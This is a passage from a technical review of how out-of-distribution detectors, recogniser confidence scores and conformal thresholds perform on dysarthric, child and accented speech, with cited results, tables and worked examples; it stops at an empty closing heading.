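Ding and colleagues argue that the problem comes from computing likelihood on pixels, not from likelihood itself. They pass each picture through a pretrained encoder and train a diffusion model on the resulting vectors. They compute the likelihood with the same kind of path integral and trace estimate used for a CNF. In this space, CIFAR-10 pictures generally had higher likelihoods than pictures of house numbers, as they should.

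For a larger test, they treated ImageNet as familiar and averaged the AUROC over four collections of other pictures.

| Encoder | Training of the encoder | kNN | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| DINO | Self-supervised | 0.873 | 0.872 |
| MAE | Self-supervised | 0.666 | 0.638 |
| ViT | With class labels | 0.925 | 0.952 |
| ResNet-50d (convolutional) | With class labels | 0.897 | 0.832 |

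On DINOv2 and DINO, the likelihood performed as well as kNN. It did better on one encoder trained with labels and clearly worse on the convolutional encoder. Ding and colleagues suspect the worse result is due to that network's longer vectors. The choice of encoder mattered much more than the choice of score. The likelihood has the advantage of needing no tuning for detection, whereas the researchers picked k for kNN from ten candidate values.

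The test most relevant to speech disorders used tissue images, treating healthy tissue as familiar and tumours as unfamiliar. With an encoder pretrained on tissue images, the likelihood had an AUROC of 0.894 and kNN had 0.884. With DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs, the scores were only 0.613 and 0.608. A second tissue encoder gave 0.815 for the likelihood and 0.853 for kNN. If speech behaves similarly, features from a model pretrained on typical adult speech might miss differences that matter in dysarthria, and a better density model wouldn't recover them.

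The objection about coordinates also applies to learned features. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that likelihood is the optimal detector if unfamiliar data are spread uniformly. But data that are uniform in one set of coordinates aren't uniform after a nonlinear change. Anyone who thresholds the likelihood of WavLM vectors is therefore treating unfamiliar speech as if it were spread evenly through WavLM's feature space. That is as doubtful for dysarthria here as it was in the proof for kNN. The defence of learned features has to be the practical one that a good encoder places unusual inputs where familiar ones are sparse.

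The closest thing to this remedy in speech is MixGoP. Its scores tracked severity far better on self-supervised features than on mel spectrograms, the kind of input on which F5-TTS computes its likelihood. This agrees with the argument of Ding and colleagues, but the evidence is indirect, because ranking patients by severity isn't the same task as detecting wrong phonemes, and F5-TTS models spectrograms far more accurately than 32 Gaussians can.

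A direct test would be to train one flow on spectrograms and another on WavLM vectors from the same healthy speakers, then score the same held-out healthy and dysarthric recordings with both. Training may not take long, since Ding and colleagues trained their diffusion model in about 12 minutes on one graphics card. Finding enough healthy speech from the same recording conditions would be harder. The two groups' likelihoods should also be plotted before a threshold is chosen, because a rule that flags only low likelihoods would miss dysarthric speech with unusually high ones.

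## Whether an uncertainty score predicts recognition errors for new speakers

Even a detector that perfectly separated dysarthric speech from healthy speech would not identify which words a dictation program had transcribed wrongly. Detecting unfamiliar speech is a different task from detecting errors, because programs transcribe some unfamiliar speech correctly and also make mistakes on familiar speech.

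| | Right transcript | Wrong transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar speech | A healthy adult reads "Close the door" and the recogniser writes exactly that | A healthy adult clearly says the surname "Nguyen" and the recogniser writes "win" |
| Unfamiliar speech | A mildly dysarthric TORGO speaker reads a sentence (the leading recognisers had error rates of 1 to 2%) | A severely dysarthric TORGO speaker reads a sentence (the best recogniser had an error rate of 51.8%) |

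Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a model's scope as the inputs it gets right. A better recogniser therefore has a wider scope, even if the reference speakers stay the same.

Researchers measured how many of an image classifier's errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch, using each image's true origin as the detector's output. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, which the classifier could only get wrong, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. Dysarthria is more like blurring than like a new kind of object, and when the unfamiliar images were blurred, pixelated or brightened copies of familiar ones, the detector missed more errors and rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

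A high AUROC for detecting errors in a mixed group of speakers can come entirely from differences in error rate between speakers. Suppose a recogniser gets 2% of healthy speakers' words wrong and 52% of severely dysarthric speakers' words, and a detector flags every word from a dysarthric speaker. In 1,000 words from each group, the detector catches 520 of the 540 errors, and its AUROC is 0.82. But it gives all 1,000 dysarthric words the same score, so it can't help decide which of them to check. If the dysarthric speakers are instead mild cases with an error rate of 2%, the same detector catches 20 of 40 errors and its AUROC is 0.5.

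The best score can also depend on whether the task is to detect unfamiliar inputs or errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors and found that they ranked differently on the two tasks for images. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites recent studies in which methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs were generally worse at detecting failures.

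For error detection, Guérin and colleagues suggest fitting the detector only on training examples that the classifier gets right. With one detector, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of flags that were correct stayed at about 68%. The equivalent for speech would be to remove from the reference data any healthy segments that the recogniser transcribed wrongly. That makes sense for predicting errors, but it could make a measure of atypical speech worse, because some of those segments would be rare but healthy pronunciations.

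### The "wrong questions" argument

Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors don't measure whether an input is unfamiliar at all. Their argument has five steps.

1. A detector of unfamiliar inputs should estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution.
2. A classifier trained only on familiar data learns whatever separates the familiar classes, and has no reason to learn what separates them from anything else.
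3. The classifier's uncertainty measures how hard it is to choose between the familiar labels. A familiar input can be ambiguous, and an unfamiliar one can clearly favour one label.
4. Feature distance measures how far an input is from the training data in terms of what the classifier learned. An unfamiliar input can be close to the training data in those terms.
5. Neither quantity is the probability in the first step, so both lead to errors that a better formula can't remove.

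The evidence for the third step comes from images and text. Familiar photographs with several correct labels had high uncertainty, and logit-based scores separated them from unfamiliar photographs with an AUROC of only about 0.6. On average across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones. A text classifier with 96.3% accuracy on its own task accepted over 92% of examples from each of two other datasets. In speech, "there" and "their" are ambiguous to a recogniser whoever says them, while a dysarthric /t/ that sounds like a clear /d/ may cause no uncertainty.

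Li and colleagues describe a problem with the fourth step that remains even when the features contain the relevant difference. Using only the feature directions most helpful for detecting a particular unfamiliar dataset raised the AUROC of a Mahalanobis score by over 10 points on average. But with one network, the directions that helped for one dataset made detection worse on others. Directions chosen to detect slurring might similarly miss a hoarse voice, and choosing them requires examples of the target speech.

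Common remedies also have limits. Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about a model's parameters, which vanishes with unlimited familiar data even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. Training a network to be uncertain about examples of unfamiliar images reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over 10%. Adding an "anything else" class worked only for inputs similar to the examples in that class. A network with cups and skyscrapers in the class could reject bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice.

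The strongest reply is that catching errors doesn't require the probability in the first step. If a recogniser's confidence is calibrated, it already gives the chance that each word is wrong, so ambiguity between labels is the right thing to measure. This fits the large image comparison described earlier, in which plain softmax confidence was the best overall at detecting failures. Li and colleagues partly agree, saying that many applications should handle mild changes, such as images from a different hospital, instead of just flagging them. Most speech recognition applications should do the same.

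The reply assumes that the probabilities stay accurate for new speakers, but a population shift could change that. A confident wrong transcript is a failure whether the aim is to detect unfamiliar speech or to detect errors. The "wrong questions" argument therefore counts against using confidence to identify a population, but researchers have to measure whether it can identify wrong words.

A detector can appear to fail because the test is faulty. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector on scanned documents, but the supposedly unfamiliar class, memos, was in the data used to train the model and fit the detector. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC was 0.911. The same mistake could happen with speech if a large public corpus used as the healthy reference already contains accented or dysarthric speakers.

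Balachandran suggests that this mistake may be present when a classifier trained on labels separates the two groups almost perfectly but no ordinary detector reaches an AUROC of 0.65. With speech, different microphones could also produce that pattern, because a trained classifier might pick up the difference when a detector does not. The study still supports Li and colleagues overall. After the correction, trained classifiers separated the groups with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00 across 19 tests, and no detector without labels matched them.

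### How recognisers produce confidence

Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser from OpenAI, writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, a softmax function gives every token in the vocabulary a probability based on the sound and the tokens written so far. The probability of the token Whisper chooses is the simplest measure of its confidence.

For a transcript with $L$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_L$, the log probabilities add up:

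$$\log P(\text{transcript}\mid\text{sound})=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log P(y_l\mid y_1,\dots,y_{l-1},\text{sound})$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole transcript has a probability of 0.36. Longer transcripts almost always have lower probabilities, so researchers usually divide the sum of the log probabilities by the number of tokens, $L$. Here that gives −0.34, equivalent to a probability of 0.71 for each token. Some papers call the result a sequence likelihood, but it is based on the posterior probability of the words given the sound. Like other posteriors, it can be high for a sound unlike anything in the training data.

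An ensemble runs several recognisers trained from different random starting points. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) splits the ensemble's total uncertainty, which is the entropy of the recognisers' averaged probabilities, into two parts. One part is the average entropy of the individual recognisers. The remainder, called knowledge uncertainty, measures how much the recognisers disagree.

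Suppose two models choose between "bat" and "pat". If both give each word a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is 0.69 and the knowledge uncertainty is 0, because both models rate the sound as ambiguous. If one gives "bat" 0.99 and the other gives "pat" 0.99, the total is still 0.69, but 0.64 of it is knowledge uncertainty.

Researchers can also train a second network, called a confidence model, to predict whether each word the recogniser outputs is right or wrong. They label the training words by aligning the recogniser's transcripts with correct ones. This can correct overconfidence, but Malinin and Gales point out that the second network can also fail when the speech changes.

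Better calibration doesn't guarantee better error detection. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* found that in heavy noise, 11.1% of Whisper's tokens were wrong but had confidence above 0.7. A correction that lowered the confidence of suspicious tokens reduced this share to 6.6%. But the equal error rate, which is the share of wrong tokens accepted when the threshold is set so that the same share of right tokens is rejected, fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%.

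### When the recordings become less familiar

Malinin and Gales trained six recognisers on LibriSpeech, which contains recordings of English audiobooks, and combined them into an ensemble. They compared LibriSpeech's easier test set, test-clean, with three increasingly different sets: LibriSpeech's test-other, which is noisier and harder to transcribe; AMI, which contains recordings of English meetings; and French speech.

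They also tested how well the scores ranked errors by replacing the most uncertain transcripts with correct ones and tracking how quickly the error rate fell. The prediction rejection ratio summarises the result, and is 100% for a perfect ranking and 0% for an uninformative one. The last two columns of the table use the same score, the ensemble's negative log probability per token for its best transcript.

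| Test set | Best AUROC of any score, against test-clean | AUROC of the log-probability score | Rejection ratio of the log-probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| test-clean | – | – | 65.9% |
| test-other | 0.770 | 0.755 | 71.7% |
| AMI meetings | 0.979 | 0.976 | 66.8% |
| French speech | 0.999 | 0.997 | – |

As the mismatch grew from test-other to AMI, the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar speech rose from 0.755 to 0.976, but the rejection ratio, which measures how well the score ranks recognition errors, fell from 71.7% to 66.8%. An AUROC for unfamiliar speech therefore can't replace a test on errors.

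Disagreement between the recognisers added little. The best measure of it had a lower rejection ratio than the log-probability score on all three English sets. Disagreement was more useful in the translation models that Malinin and Gales also tested. When given French text instead of English, these models often copied it into the output with high confidence. Total uncertainty was then usually lower for French than for English, giving an AUROC below 0.3, while the best measure of disagreement reached 0.81.

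The recognisers are old. A single recogniser had a word error rate of 14.7% on test-other, compared with 5.3% for Whisper-large in a 2025 study. The exact AUROCs may not apply to current systems, but the contrast between detecting a shift and ranking errors is still a useful warning.

The results on test-other suggest that a mild shift between speaker groups would be hard to detect from single utterances. If scores followed bell curves of equal width in each set, a threshold that flags 5% of test-clean would flag about 27% of test-other and 89% of AMI. The score ranked errors at least as well on test-other as on test-clean, so it might still help identify wrong transcripts when the speakers seem familiar. These comparisons are only indirect evidence about speaker groups, because test-other also differs from test-clean in noise and difficulty, and AMI and the French recordings differ in speaking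 style or language as well.

### Reliable transcripts of children's speech

Transcripts can also be judged without the recogniser's probabilities. Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech*, developed simple rules for accepting whole utterances. They tested these rules on 2,129 utterances from Dutch children aged 7 to 11 and five hours of English recordings from children in grades 2 to 6. They transcribed each recording with an ordinary version of Whisper and a smaller version fine-tuned on children's speech.

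When a child reads aloud, the rule accepts a transcript only if it exactly matches the text the child was supposed to read. Dialogue has no such text, so GPT-5, a language model, checks the transcript for repeated or out-of-place words without access to the recording. A stricter rule also requires both versions of Whisper to produce the same transcript. In the table, precision is the share of accepted transcripts that were correct.

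| Material | Rule | Dutch precision | Dutch share accepted | English precision | English share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Ordinary Whisper matches the text | 80.7% | 34.0% | 97.8% | 70.6% |
| Reading | Fine-tuned Whisper matches the text | 97.2% | 42.1% | 98.2% | 65.9% |
| Reading | Both match the text | 98.3% | 26.6% | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Dialogue | GPT-5 accepts ordinary Whisper | 62.1% | 73.0% | 86.0% | 48.0% |
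| Dialogue | GPT-5 accepts fine-tuned Whisper | 88.9% | 79.4% | 83.4% | 51.4% |
| Dialogue | Both agree and GPT-5 accepts | 97.4% | 40.5% | 98.0% | 21.0% |

Agreement mattered most in dialogue. Used alone, GPT-5 accepted many wrong transcripts, probably because a wrong transcript can still be fluent. Requiring agreement raised English precision from 83.4% or 86.0% to 98.0%, but only about a fifth of the utterances were then accepted.

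The English reading results are less impressive than they look, because the children read 93.3% of the texts correctly, and assuming that every child read perfectly would be right just as often. The Dutch children misread 54.4% of their utterances, so the fine-tuned model's 97.2% precision is much more impressive.

Requiring the transcript to match the text also rejects every reading mistake that was transcribed correctly. This is fine for collecting reliable recordings, but a reading tutor needs those mistakes. The requirement also rejects more utterances from weaker readers, and the next section considers this kind of unequal effect.

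Lathouwers and colleagues suggest that ordinary confidence scores may work poorly on children's speech, but they didn't test one. Comparing their rules with token probability at the same acceptance rate would show whether the rules are better. They used agreement between the two versions of Whisper only in addition to matching the text or passing GPT-5's check. Agreement alone wouldn't require a known text or grammatical sentences, so it would be worth testing on dysarthric speech. But both versions could make the same mistake, especially if neither was trained on similar speakers.

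### Training Whisper to judge transcripts

In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) turned a copy of Whisper into a confidence model. They replaced its last layer, which normally scores the next token, with one that outputs a single number between 0 and 1. The copy receives the recording and the finished transcript. They trained it on words marked right or wrong, using about 1,700 hours of English from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings.

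One version was built from Whisper-tiny, which has 39 million parameters, and one from Whisper-large. Ordinary Whisper-large produced the transcripts. The baselines were the lowest softmax probability among a word's tokens and a conventional confidence model with 96 million parameters. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct words from incorrect ones.

| Test set | Word error rate | Softmax | Conventional model | Tiny version | Large version |
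|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice English | 10.1% | 0.862 | 0.884 | 0.897 | 0.944 |
| LibriSpeech test-clean | 2.6% | 0.783 | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.922 |
| LibriSpeech test-other | 5.3% | 0.809 | 0.849 | 0.870 | 0.920 |
| VoxPopuli English | 7.1% | 0.736 | 0.706 | 0.733 | 0.773 |
| CHiME-6 English | 25.5% | 0.694 | 0.732 | 0.865 | 0.898 |
| FLEURS English | 6.3% | 0.764 | 0.735 | 0.785 | 0.828 |
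| French audiobooks | 8.6% | 0.711 | 0.709 | 0.810 | 0.896 |
| Italian audiobooks | 17.7% | 0.728 | 0.705 | 0.682 | 0.851 |
| Portuguese audiobooks | 7.9% | 0.794 | 0.732 | 0.774 | 0.863 |

The large version was best on every set, including three languages absent from its confidence training. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute this to Whisper's original training on 680,000 hours of recordings. On a commercial recogniser's transcripts, the large version also outperformed the recogniser's own confidence scores, with an AUROC of 0.938 against 0.862.

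The paper's claims for the smaller models are too strong. It says the conventional model consistently beats softmax, but softmax had the higher AUROC on five of the eight sets from outside Common Voice. It also says the tiny version beats the conventional model on all eight, but the tiny version did worse on Italian. A confidence model trained on one dataset can therefore be less useful than plain softmax on another.

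A population's error rate alone doesn't show whether confidence scores are reliable for it. The large version's AUROC for detecting errors was 0.898 on CHiME-6, where a quarter of the words were wrong, but only 0.773 on VoxPopuli, where 7.1% were.

Aggarwal and colleagues report results by dataset and language, not by speaker group. Scores could be much less reliable for elderly, accented or dysarthric speakers than these averages suggest. One could check this by computing an AUROC over each speaker's words and comparing the groups.

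### Distance-aware confidence on new speakers

In *Distilling Distributional Uncertainty from a Gaussian Process*, Wong and Chen tested confidence in detecting stuttering in three-second clips. They deliberately used different speakers for training and testing. The training data had 15,213 clips but only four speakers.

A Gaussian process predicts a label by comparing a new input with training examples, and it becomes less certain as the input gets further from them. Its uncertainty about an input is a variance. In the simplest case, with one noise-free training example at distance $d$ and a kernel of length $l$, the variance is

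$$v=1-e^{-d^2/l^2}$$

The variance $v$ is 0 at the training example, 0.63 at a distance of $l$, and almost 1 at a distance of $3l$. For a yes-or-no decision, the process also produces an average score $m$ and calculates the probability of "yes" as $\Phi(m/\sqrt{1+v})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Far from the data, $m$ approaches 0 and the probability approaches 50%, whereas an ordinary neural network can remain almost certain.

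Gaussian processes are slow on large datasets, so Wong and Chen trained a neural network to reproduce a Gaussian process's probabilities, a technique called distillation. They tested both by discarding the least confident predictions and measuring the error rate of the rest. If confidence is reliable, this error rate should keep falling as they discard more predictions. The ordinary network's error rate eventually rose, so some of its most confident predictions on new speakers were wrong.

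To make the problem easier to see, Wong and Chen trained only on the two female speakers, and the ordinary network's confidence became less reliable. Errors among the most confident predictions rose less with the Gaussian process than with the ordinary network, and the distilled network reproduced this improvement.

The evidence for the improvement is weak because the improvement appears only in plotted curves without error bars. In the comparison with all four training speakers, the Gaussian process's confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, and the ordinary network's had 0.70.

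It is also unclear whether the distilled network learned to respond to distance. Training it on additional speakers labelled by the Gaussian process brought no improvement, although these examples should have shown it how uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Its confidence may have improved only because the Gaussian process's labels were less extreme than yes-or-no labels. Training another network on labels softened by the same amount everywhere would test this.

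Even a true Gaussian process measures distance in features that a network learned for the task, so the objection from Li and colleagues still applies. If the network maps an unfamiliar speaker's clip close to a training example, the process will give the clip low uncertainty.

A simpler approach to recognition would keep distance and confidence separate. One could compute a kNN distance and a softmax confidence for every word from a group of dysarthric speakers, then check whether distance helps find wrong words when the speaker and confidence are the same. If it doesn't, distance may still help describe a patient's speech, but it wouldn't improve warnings about transcription errors.

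## Setting a threshold and testing it on a new group of speakers

Anyone who uses a score must decide how high it has to be before the system acts on it. AUROC doesn't help with this, because it summarises every possible threshold at once, and thresholds from other datasets don't carry over. The usual solution is to score healthy speakers who played no part in the fitting:

1. Hold out some of the reference speakers and fit the score on the others.
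2. Give each held-out speaker one score, calculated as it will be in use. If the system will judge callers on ten sentences, average ten sentences for each held-out speaker too, because averages over more sentences vary less.
3. Choose the share of healthy speakers that the system may flag by mistake, and set the threshold from the held-out scores to match.
4. Score further speakers from every group that will use the system. Count the false alarms among healthy speakers and the misses among those the score should catch, and report both for each group.

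The procedure is simple, but the public dysarthria datasets are too small for it.

### How many healthy speakers a threshold needs

Conformal p-values turn a ranking of speakers into a false-alarm rate without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use them to test whether a new observation comes from the same distribution as a reference set. If high scores mean unfamiliar speech and there are $n$ held-out speakers, a new speaker's p-value is

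$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of held-out speakers who score at least as high}}{n+1}$$

Suppose there are 19 held-out speakers and two of them score higher than the new speaker. The p-value is 3/20, or 0.15, so a rule that flags p-values of 0.05 or less does not flag the new speaker. With 19 held-out speakers, the rule flags only someone who scores higher than all of them.

The guarantee depends on the speakers being exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the 20 is equally probable. A healthy newcomer is then no more likely than any of the others to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20. With n held-out speakers, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n+1). If n is less than 19, this is above 0.05, and the rule can't flag anyone, however strange their speech.

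| Dataset | Healthy speakers | Smallest p-value with all of them held out | Smallest p-value with about half used for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | 7 | 12.5% | 25.0% (3 held out) |
| SSNCE | 10 | 9.1% | 16.7% (5 held out) |
| UASpeech | 11 | 8.3% | 16.7% (5 held out) |

Holding out each speaker in turn would give a score for all 11 UASpeech speakers, but the smallest possible p-value would still be 1/12. The simple guarantee also requires one fixed scoring function, and this method fits 11 slightly different ones.

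A stronger assumption can partly make up for having too few speakers. If healthy speakers' scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold 2.08 standard deviations above the mean of TORGO's seven healthy speakers would give a 5% false-alarm rate on average. But the rate depends on the upper tail of the distribution, and seven speakers are too few to show its shape.

A rule that also flags suspiciously low scores, to catch unfamiliar speech with an unusually high likelihood, needs even more speakers. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) constructs two-sided intervals from ranked scores, and these require at least 39 speakers at the 5% level.

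Bates and colleagues warn that the false-alarm rate is correct only on average over all the sets of speakers one might have held out. If the held-out set happens to contain nobody with an unusual voice, the threshold will be too low for later speakers. With 19 speakers and the threshold at the highest score, there is a 14% chance (0.9^19) that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%. With 99 speakers and the threshold at the fifth-highest score, that chance is 2.5%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 5% with the threshold at the highest score, one needs 59 speakers, since 0.95^59 is just below 0.05. Bates and colleagues construct p-values with this stronger kind of guarantee for all thresholds at once, though using them sometimes catches fewer outliers.

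Setting a threshold on more speakers doesn't help if they differ from the people who will use the system. A threshold set on 200 students in a quiet room may not work for retired people on the telephone. The noise that Schu and colleagues measured in UASpeech creates the same problem, because a threshold set on the cleaner control recordings might flag healthy people recorded in the patients' conditions. Matching the average noise level wouldn't be enough, because noise also varied more among the dysarthric recordings, where the signal-to-noise ratio had a standard deviation of 16.1 decibels, compared with 11.5 among the control recordings.

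The guarantee also says nothing about misses. A score made of random numbers would satisfy it perfectly and catch 5% of speakers with dysarthria.

### Why more recordings can't replace more speakers

TORGO's seven healthy speakers supplied 156 recordings, but recordings of one person share a voice, a way of speaking and often a room. Dunn and colleagues point out that if even one subject contributes several observations, an observation from a new subject is no longer exchangeable with the whole set. Their simplest remedy is to draw one observation at random from each subject, which would leave only seven values here.

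A single draw wastes most of the data, and another draw could give a noticeably different threshold. Dunn and colleagues therefore also repeat the draw many times and average the p-values. They prove that the error rate is then at most twice the chosen rate, but in their simulations it stayed close to the chosen rate or below it. They also tried pooling all the observations with equal weight for each subject. This gave the narrowest intervals, but too many new observations fell outside them when there were about 35 subjects or fewer.

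An overall false-alarm rate of 5% can also vary widely between speakers. A system that flags every sentence from one healthy speaker in 20 and none from the other 19 has a false-alarm rate of 5% per sentence. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) develops a stronger guarantee for independent repeated measurements, which limits how far errors can concentrate in particular cases. This guarantee makes the prediction sets wider, especially when the underlying model is poorly calibrated. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) covers new groups for which some observations are already available, so it could suit a service that has a few earlier recordings of a returning caller.

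The loss of information from repeated recordings is easy to calculate for an average. If each speaker contributes $m$ utterances and the scores of two utterances by the same speaker have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ utterances are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 8 speakers with 50 utterances each and a correlation of 0.5, this is 400/25.5, or about 16. Recording 5,000 utterances per speaker would still give only 16, while adding eight more speakers with 50 utterances each would give 31. TORGO's 413 test recordings from eight dysarthric speakers are close to this example in size, although the correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. (The 16 describes the precision of an average. For a conformal p-value, eight speakers still count as eight.)

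Treating sentences from the same speaker as independent can also make a false-alarm rate look far too certain. If a detector fitted on other people flagged none of SSNCE's ten healthy speakers, its true false-alarm rate per speaker could still be as high as 26%, the one-sided 95% upper limit. Treating their 2,600 sentences as independent would lower that limit to about 0.1%.

Calculating a p-value for each utterance and combining them with Fisher's method does not avoid the problem either. Bates and colleagues prove that this fails because all the p-values depend on the same held-out data. When there are three times as many test points as held-out points, a test intended to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 20.5% in large samples. Their proof assumes independent test points, so the rate would probably be even higher for utterances from one speaker.

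### How often a flag is right

In an invented example, a telephone service has 1,000 callers, of whom 50 have dysarthria. Its detector flags 60% of the callers with dysarthria and 5% of the others. In a second scenario, 200 of the callers without dysarthria have an accent absent from the reference speech, and the detector flags 20% of those 200.

| | Callers | Share flagged | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|---|
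| **Scenario 1** | | | |
| Dysarthria | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| No dysarthria | 950 | 5% | 47.5 |
| **Scenario 2** | | | |
| Dysarthria | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| No dysarthria, familiar accent | 750 | 5% | 37.5 |
| No dysarthria, unfamiliar accent | 200 | 20% | 40 |

The share of correct flags falls from 39% (30 of 77.5) in the first scenario to 28% (30 of 107.5) in the second. Callers with the unfamiliar accent make up a fifth of all callers but receive 37% of the flags, all of them wrong.

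In a speech clinic where half of 1,000 patients had dysarthria, the detector from the first scenario would flag 300 of the 500 with dysarthria and 25 of the 500 without it, so 92% of its flags would be right. Its AUROC could be the same in both settings. The 60% detection rate also needs a breakdown by severity, because the detector might catch all of 25 severe cases but only 5 of 25 mild ones.

Bates and colleagues show how to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong, which is about 61% in the first scenario. To hold it at 10% among 1,000 callers, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest number $k$ for which $k$ callers have p-values of at most $0.1\times k/1000$, and flags those callers. This controls the rate on average even with conformal p-values. But flagging 30 callers requires p-values of 0.003 or less, and therefore at least 333 held-out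 speakers. The procedure also counts a flag as correct whenever the caller comes from outside the reference population, so a healthy caller with an unfamiliar accent would count as a correct discovery even if the service wanted to find dysarthria.

### Evidence that some groups get more false alarms

The 20% rate is invented, but real detectors of synthetic speech show a similar pattern. *FairSSD* (2024) tested six of them on 1.7 million samples of genuine speech, divided into 28 demographic sets. They wrongly flagged men, teenagers, people in their 60s, and speakers with South Asian or Australian accents more often than other groups. They were also biased against people with speech impairments. These systems detect synthesis rather than unfamiliar speakers, so the rates won't carry over to kNN or MixGoP. But the results show that a detector can mistake an uncommon way of speaking for a sign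 of something else.

Such differences are easy to miss. *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that studies in that field rarely use fairness measures and instead rely on accuracy or the equal error rate, which don't show how errors differ between groups.

*Factors Affecting the Performance of Automated Speaker Verification* (2023) studied speaker verification, which checks whether a recording comes from a particular person, in 659 participants in Alzheimer's trials. Performance was worse for people over 70 and tended to fall as the disease became more severe. It was better for non-native speakers of English than for native ones, so the less common group isn't always at a disadvantage. *Quantifying the effect of speech pathology on automatic and human speaker verification* (2024) found that speech disorders reduced the performance of automatic systems.

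On TORGO, by contrast, *InterBias-SV* (2026) reports average equal error rates over 12 speech encoders of 31.8% for healthy speakers and 32.6%, 30.2% and 32.7% for speakers with mild, moderate and severe dysarthria. These differences are much smaller than the variation between encoders, which had a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points in every group. Each figure comes from over 37,000 comparisons, but TORGO has only 15 speakers. An equal error rate calculated within a group uses the threshold at which that group's miss and false-alarm rates are equal, so groups with the same equal error rate can have very different false-alarm rates when a product applies one threshold to everyone.

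In *Inclusive Speaker Verification with Adaptive thresholding*, Jain and Wang (2021) found that when they held the rate of wrongly accepted impostors equal across groups, the rate of wrongly rejected users differed by gender and age. Separate thresholds reduced wrongful rejections for some groups, including certain age groups of children.

In the telephone example, a separate threshold for the unfamiliar accent could lower its false alarms to 5% and restore the 39% figure. But that threshold would be higher, so the detector would miss more people who have both that accent and dysarthria. Each group would also need at least 19 held-out speakers, and the service would have to know each caller's group. Jain and Wang use known information about the user or a second model that estimates age and gender, which can also make mistakes.

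Another option is to add speakers with the accent to the reference data, but this widens what counts as familiar, so some distorted sounds may pass as ordinary. *Speech as Biomarker for Multidisease Screening* (Botelho, 2024) describes a framework that divides the reference population into groups and estimates normal ranges for clinically meaningful speech features. Deviations from these ranges help detect Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease.

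### Missed patients and widening gaps

Besides raising false alarms, a detector can miss an unfamiliar group that needs a warning. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested this on hospital records. They trained models to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, left some groups out of the training data, and checked whether uncertainty scores could be used to identify those patients as unfamiliar. The groups were defined by age, ethnicity, gender, diagnosis and type of admission.

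On records from a Boston hospital, every method failed except on newborns, the group that differed most from the other patients, though density models failed less badly than classifiers. Predictions were clearly worse for emergency admissions, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74 compared with about 0.85 for most models on patients overall. The uncertainty scores for these admissions were barely better than guessing, so the system would have given these patients poor predictions without a warning.

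Ulmer and colleagues tested whether models could detect that records from a separate collection, covering many US hospitals, were unfamiliar, and the density models did best. But mortality predictions carried over well between the two collections, so a warning would have been largely unnecessary. A speech detector could likewise flag a new microphone yet miss a group of speakers whose speech the recogniser handles poorly. The comparison is loose because the hospital models used tables of measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that the density models missed some patient groups because those patients were scattered among the others in the data, which could also happen with speakers who have mild dysarthria.

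Selective classification, in which a system withholds its least confident outputs, can widen the gaps between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested it on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. In each dataset, the model could rely on a misleading cue, such as the word "not", which it could take as a sign that two sentences contradict each other. The researchers grouped examples by their correct label and whether the cue was present.

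On the sentence task, a threshold that withheld half of the answers raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, widening the gap between them from 12 to 20 points. On a task of recognising hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model withheld more answers, because its most confident answers for that group were the most likely to be wrong. A speech recogniser that confidently replaces slurred words with common ones could behave the same way.

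Jones and colleagues then trained models to have similar accuracy in every group when no answers were withheld. With these models, withholding answers improved accuracy for all groups. The method requires group labels during training, and speech datasets often lack them. The result still suggests that improving recognition for a poorly served group is a better first step than adjusting the threshold. None of their data was speech, and a misleading cue differs from a population shift, so the size of the effect for new speakers is unknown.

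### What should happen after a flag

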